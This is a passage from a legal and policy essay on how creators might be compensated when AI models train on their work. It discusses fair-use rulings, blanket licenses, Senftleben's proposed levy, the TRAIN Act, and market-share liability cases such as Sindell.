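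Judge Chhabria developed this argument in *Kadrey*, two days after Alsup's ruling. He expected more harm to ordinary romance and spy novels than to famous authors' books. Meta won because the writers had presented almost no evidence of dilution, but Chhabria warned that "in many circumstances it will be illegal" to train on protected works without permission (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*, 2025). The US Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory a few weeks earlier (Troutman, 2025).

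Alsup had compared the authors' complaint to objecting to teaching "schoolchildren to write well" (quoted in Mass Law Blog). Chhabria answered that teaching children does not give one person the means to produce countless competing books with little effort. He is right that the scale is different. But copyright has never protected authors from competition as such, and a model trained only on licensed romances could flood the same market with competing novels and do the same harm.

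Attribution decay also complicates claims of market dilution. If Meta had left out one writer's novel, its model would almost certainly compete with her just as well, so her book alone seems to have caused no dilution. The Supreme Court's test helps her because it requires courts to consider what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. A judge can therefore consider how copying novels in general affects the market.

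A romance novelist claiming market dilution would still need evidence. Suppose sales of older romances fell 20% in the two years after a generator appeared, while sales in a genre with few AI-written books fell 5%. The 15-point difference might be due to dilution, if nothing else had changed in the romance market. That evidence would help defeat the fair use defense, but she would recover for the unauthorized copy of her novel, not for dilution itself, so she would not need to trace any output to her book.

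Later rulings have not settled the question. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the September 2026 decision against Ross as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross's search tool competed with Westlaw, so the judges could rely on ordinary competition between two similar products. Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the reasoning will spread to generative AI cases. But a company whose chatbot writes romances competes less obviously with any one novelist.

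The next important decision may come from Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined cases against OpenAI. The law professor Sag (2026) told him in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that individual rights are a poor fit for a speculative, collective harm. This describes the difficulty well, but it also supports a collective remedy. Copyright Alliance (2026), Madigan's organization, replied that market harm counts and that a market for training licenses already exists. If Stein accepts the dilution argument, AI companies will have a stronger reason to pay for licenses.

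### Blanket licenses

Under a blanket license, a company pays once for a whole repertoire. American radio stations have long bought such licenses from ASCAP, a society of songwriters and music publishers. Stations pay a share of their revenue and can play anything in the catalog. They can pay without tracing anything, but ASCAP divides the money according to which songs people played. That requires a record of plays, and an AI model doesn't produce one.

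GEMA began offering a license for music generators in 2024. Operators would pay 30% of their net income, plus a share of what the generated music earns later. An operator that expects to win in court has little reason to pay such a high price. The Swedish license sold to Songfox avoids part of the ASCAP problem by dividing the training fee equally among the licensed works.

Sag argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible, while the Copyright Alliance points to the licenses companies have already signed. An AI company can negotiate with Warner or a large publisher, but not with everyone who has posted a recipe online.

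In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a mandatory blanket license that would let developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed. Developers would pay a percentage of the worldwide revenue from their AI systems, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, and would owe nothing until they commercialized a system. A single body made up of organizations representing copyright owners would collect and distribute the money. Creators could not opt out, but those who didn't belong to the organizations could register their works and claim a share.

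Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and wanted an exception for text and data mining instead. For creators, the largest gap in the plan is how to divide the money. A percentage of revenue is easy to collect, but someone still has to decide how much film, music, books and journalism should each receive, and then how much each person within those groups should receive.

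### Levies on AI revenue

A levy is a compulsory charge that doesn't depend on permission or proof of copying. Germany introduced one in 1965 because people were recording music at home on tape machines and nobody could know which songs they copied. The music collecting society GEMA had tried to make sellers of tape recorders collect buyers' names from their identity cards, but the Federal Court of Justice refused to require this in 1964, partly because enforcing copyright inside people's homes would invade their privacy. The 1965 law charged the makers of the machines, and collecting societies divided the money.

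Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, has proposed something similar for generative AI. Companies that offer generators would pay a levy on output that can replace human writing, art or music. Collecting societies would put the money into social and cultural funds for human creators. A company would owe the levy even if it had trained only on licensed or public-domain works, because the levy is meant to address the displacement of human work. Unlike the theory in *Kadrey*, the levy would compensate creators for dilution directly.

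A projection quoted in the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) puts the revenue of AI music platforms at about €4 billion in 2028. A 5% levy on that would raise €200 million. An equal split among the roughly five million creators whose societies belong to CISAC, the global confederation that commissioned the projection, would give each of them €40. The same money could fund 10,000 grants of €20,000. Grants would make a real difference to their recipients, but a committee would have to choose who got them, and most contributors would get nothing.

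| Scheme | Who pays | On what base | How the money is divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* settlement | Anthropic | Fixed sum for past downloads | Equally per claimed book, then between author and publisher |
| GEMA's license | Music generators that sign | 30% of net income, plus later earnings | Through GEMA to its members |
| India's proposal | Developers of commercial AI systems | Percentage of worldwide revenue | Through one central body to copyright organizations and registered creators |
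| Senftleben's levy | Companies offering generators | Output that can replace human work | Social and cultural funds |

### Finding out what went into the model

The *Bartz* settlement worked because the works could be listed from the pirate collections' catalogs and the lawsuit forced Anthropic to reveal which files it had downloaded. Most developers keep their training data secret, so the administrators of a fund that paid for works used in training would not know whom to pay. They could pay everyone who registered, but paying people whose work no developer had used would leave less for those whose work was used.

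The TRAIN Act, a US Senate bill sponsored by Peter Welch, would give copyright owners a way to find out whether a developer had trained on their work. An owner who believed in good faith that this had happened could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over copies of the training material, or records detailed enough to identify the owner's works in it. If the developer refused, courts would presume that it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise. Andersen could search LAION's public datasets for her work, and the bill would give a similar chance to owners whose work may be in a secret dataset.

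The bill is a limited basis for payment because it helps one owner at a time, and each must already suspect a particular developer. A fund would need a full list of the works used, including copies with the authors' names removed, in a form that software could match with registers of authors. Developers will object that their choice of data is a trade secret. A fund could meet much of that objection by letting an auditor see the list and publishing only the payments.

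A levy like Senftleben's needs the least disclosure. It can be calculated from company accounts alone, because it isn't meant to pay people for what a model learned from them. Any scheme that is meant to do this requires knowing which works the model was trained on, even if no outputs are traced.

### Hunters and pills

Courts have sometimes awarded damages to people who could not prove who injured them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired shotguns toward a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit his eye. He couldn't tell whose gun it came from. California's highest court held both men liable unless one could prove that his shot had missed, because both had been careless and Summers had done nothing wrong.

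In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court faced about 200 possible defendants. Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother took during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and decades later nobody could tell which had supplied the pills. The court let her sue companies that together accounted for a substantial share of the market. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

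If companies with 40%, 30% and 20% of the market lost a $1 million case, they would pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000. Under a later California ruling, the claimant would not recover the remaining $100,000. A company might pay in cases that did not involve its pills and pay too little in others, but over thousands of cases, a company that sold 40% of the pills would pay for about 40% of the harm. Royalty pools are fair in the same way, since their payments are right on average but often wrong in a particular case.

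The comparison with AI fails because one company's pills caused each daughter's illness, even though nobody knew which company. Thousands of painters may each have contributed a little to the portrait of the old sailor, so there is no single painter for a missing record to identify. Sindell also knew she was injured but not whom to sue, whereas the painters know which company runs the generator but not which of them it should pay.

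The pills were also interchangeable, so a company's share of sales was a good estimate of its share of the harm, but an artist's share of the training files is a poor estimate of her influence. Above all, Sindell had suffered an injury that the law recognizes, but a portrait that copies nobody's expression infringes no copyright.

Dividing liability by market share works better when the uncertainty is about which operator caused the loss. An illustrator might lose a book cover commission to a generated picture and be unable to learn which generator the publisher used. If the law treated that loss as an injury, she could recover from the operators in proportion to their sales. Courts are unlikely to treat it that way, because losing a job to a competitor is not a legal wrong. Legislation could produce much the same result through a levy, with an operator that earns 40% of the industry's revenue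 paying 40% of the fund.

### Objections to pooled payment

Many creators object to AI training at any price, and a mandatory license would take away their right to refuse. In 2024, Spain's government drafted a decree that would have let collecting societies license works for AI training on behalf of non-members who did not opt out. It withdrew the decree after creators protested. The *Bartz* settlement is easier to accept because it pays for past conduct and gives Anthropic no permission for future conduct. Owners could also opt out, and 350 did, removing 1,802 works. India's plan would permit future training as well, and creators could not opt out even if they cared more about consent than about a small payment.

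Pools also tend to favor prolific creators. Under equal payment per work, a songwriter with one song that every model has absorbed gets a hundredth of what a colleague with a hundred forgotten songs receives. Paying by sales or streams would help her, and the data already exist. But most of the money would go to people who are already successful, and a song can sell well without influencing a model much. In any continuing scheme, equal payment per work also lets people collect more money by adding works. Nobody could do this in *Bartz* because the list covered only files that Anthropic had already downloaded. A permanent fund would have to keep out people who upload thousands of AI-written books.

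Every payment pool excludes some works, and the *Bartz* settlement excludes unregistered ones, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement FAQ*. Several Italian publishers, including Garzanti and Longanesi, asked the court to expand the settlement, but it refused. Owners of omitted books can still sue, but without timely registration they generally can't claim fixed damages, so few could afford to. A registration requirement would also exclude most illustrators and bloggers, who never register anything.

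In *ARTificial*, Mantegna (2024) argues against stretching copyright to deal with generative AI, though she accepts that companies should compensate the people whose work trains their models. She worries that stronger copyright would mostly benefit companies that can afford to enforce it, and that intermediaries would capture the money before it reached artists. It would also weaken fair use, which much of the internet relies on. She adds that payment through copyright would separate artists from others whose labor goes into a model, such as data labelers, who would get nothing.

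The settlement offers mixed evidence for her argument. Large publishers will collect much of the money, and lawyers received more than $100 million. But owners claimed 93% of the listed works, far more than usual in class actions, which weakens her warning that people entitled to compensation may not pursue it. The default split also reserves half the payment for trade authors. Her argument about dilution is stronger. If a court treated competition from dissimilar books as a copyright harm, a large publisher could use that argument against small rivals, including people who use AI for part of their work. A levy would avoid that risk because it would pay creators without giving anyone a new right to stop a book.

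Pooled payment does almost nothing for the people in the defamation and privacy cases. Holmen may not have written any of ChatGPT's training data, and his complaint is about what the model wrote about him. A legislature could use part of a levy to compensate people whom AI systems falsely accuse, which would spare them from proving fault. But the Munich publishers and the doctor in Aachen wanted Google to stop repeating the accusation, and a payment from a fund would not remove the summary.
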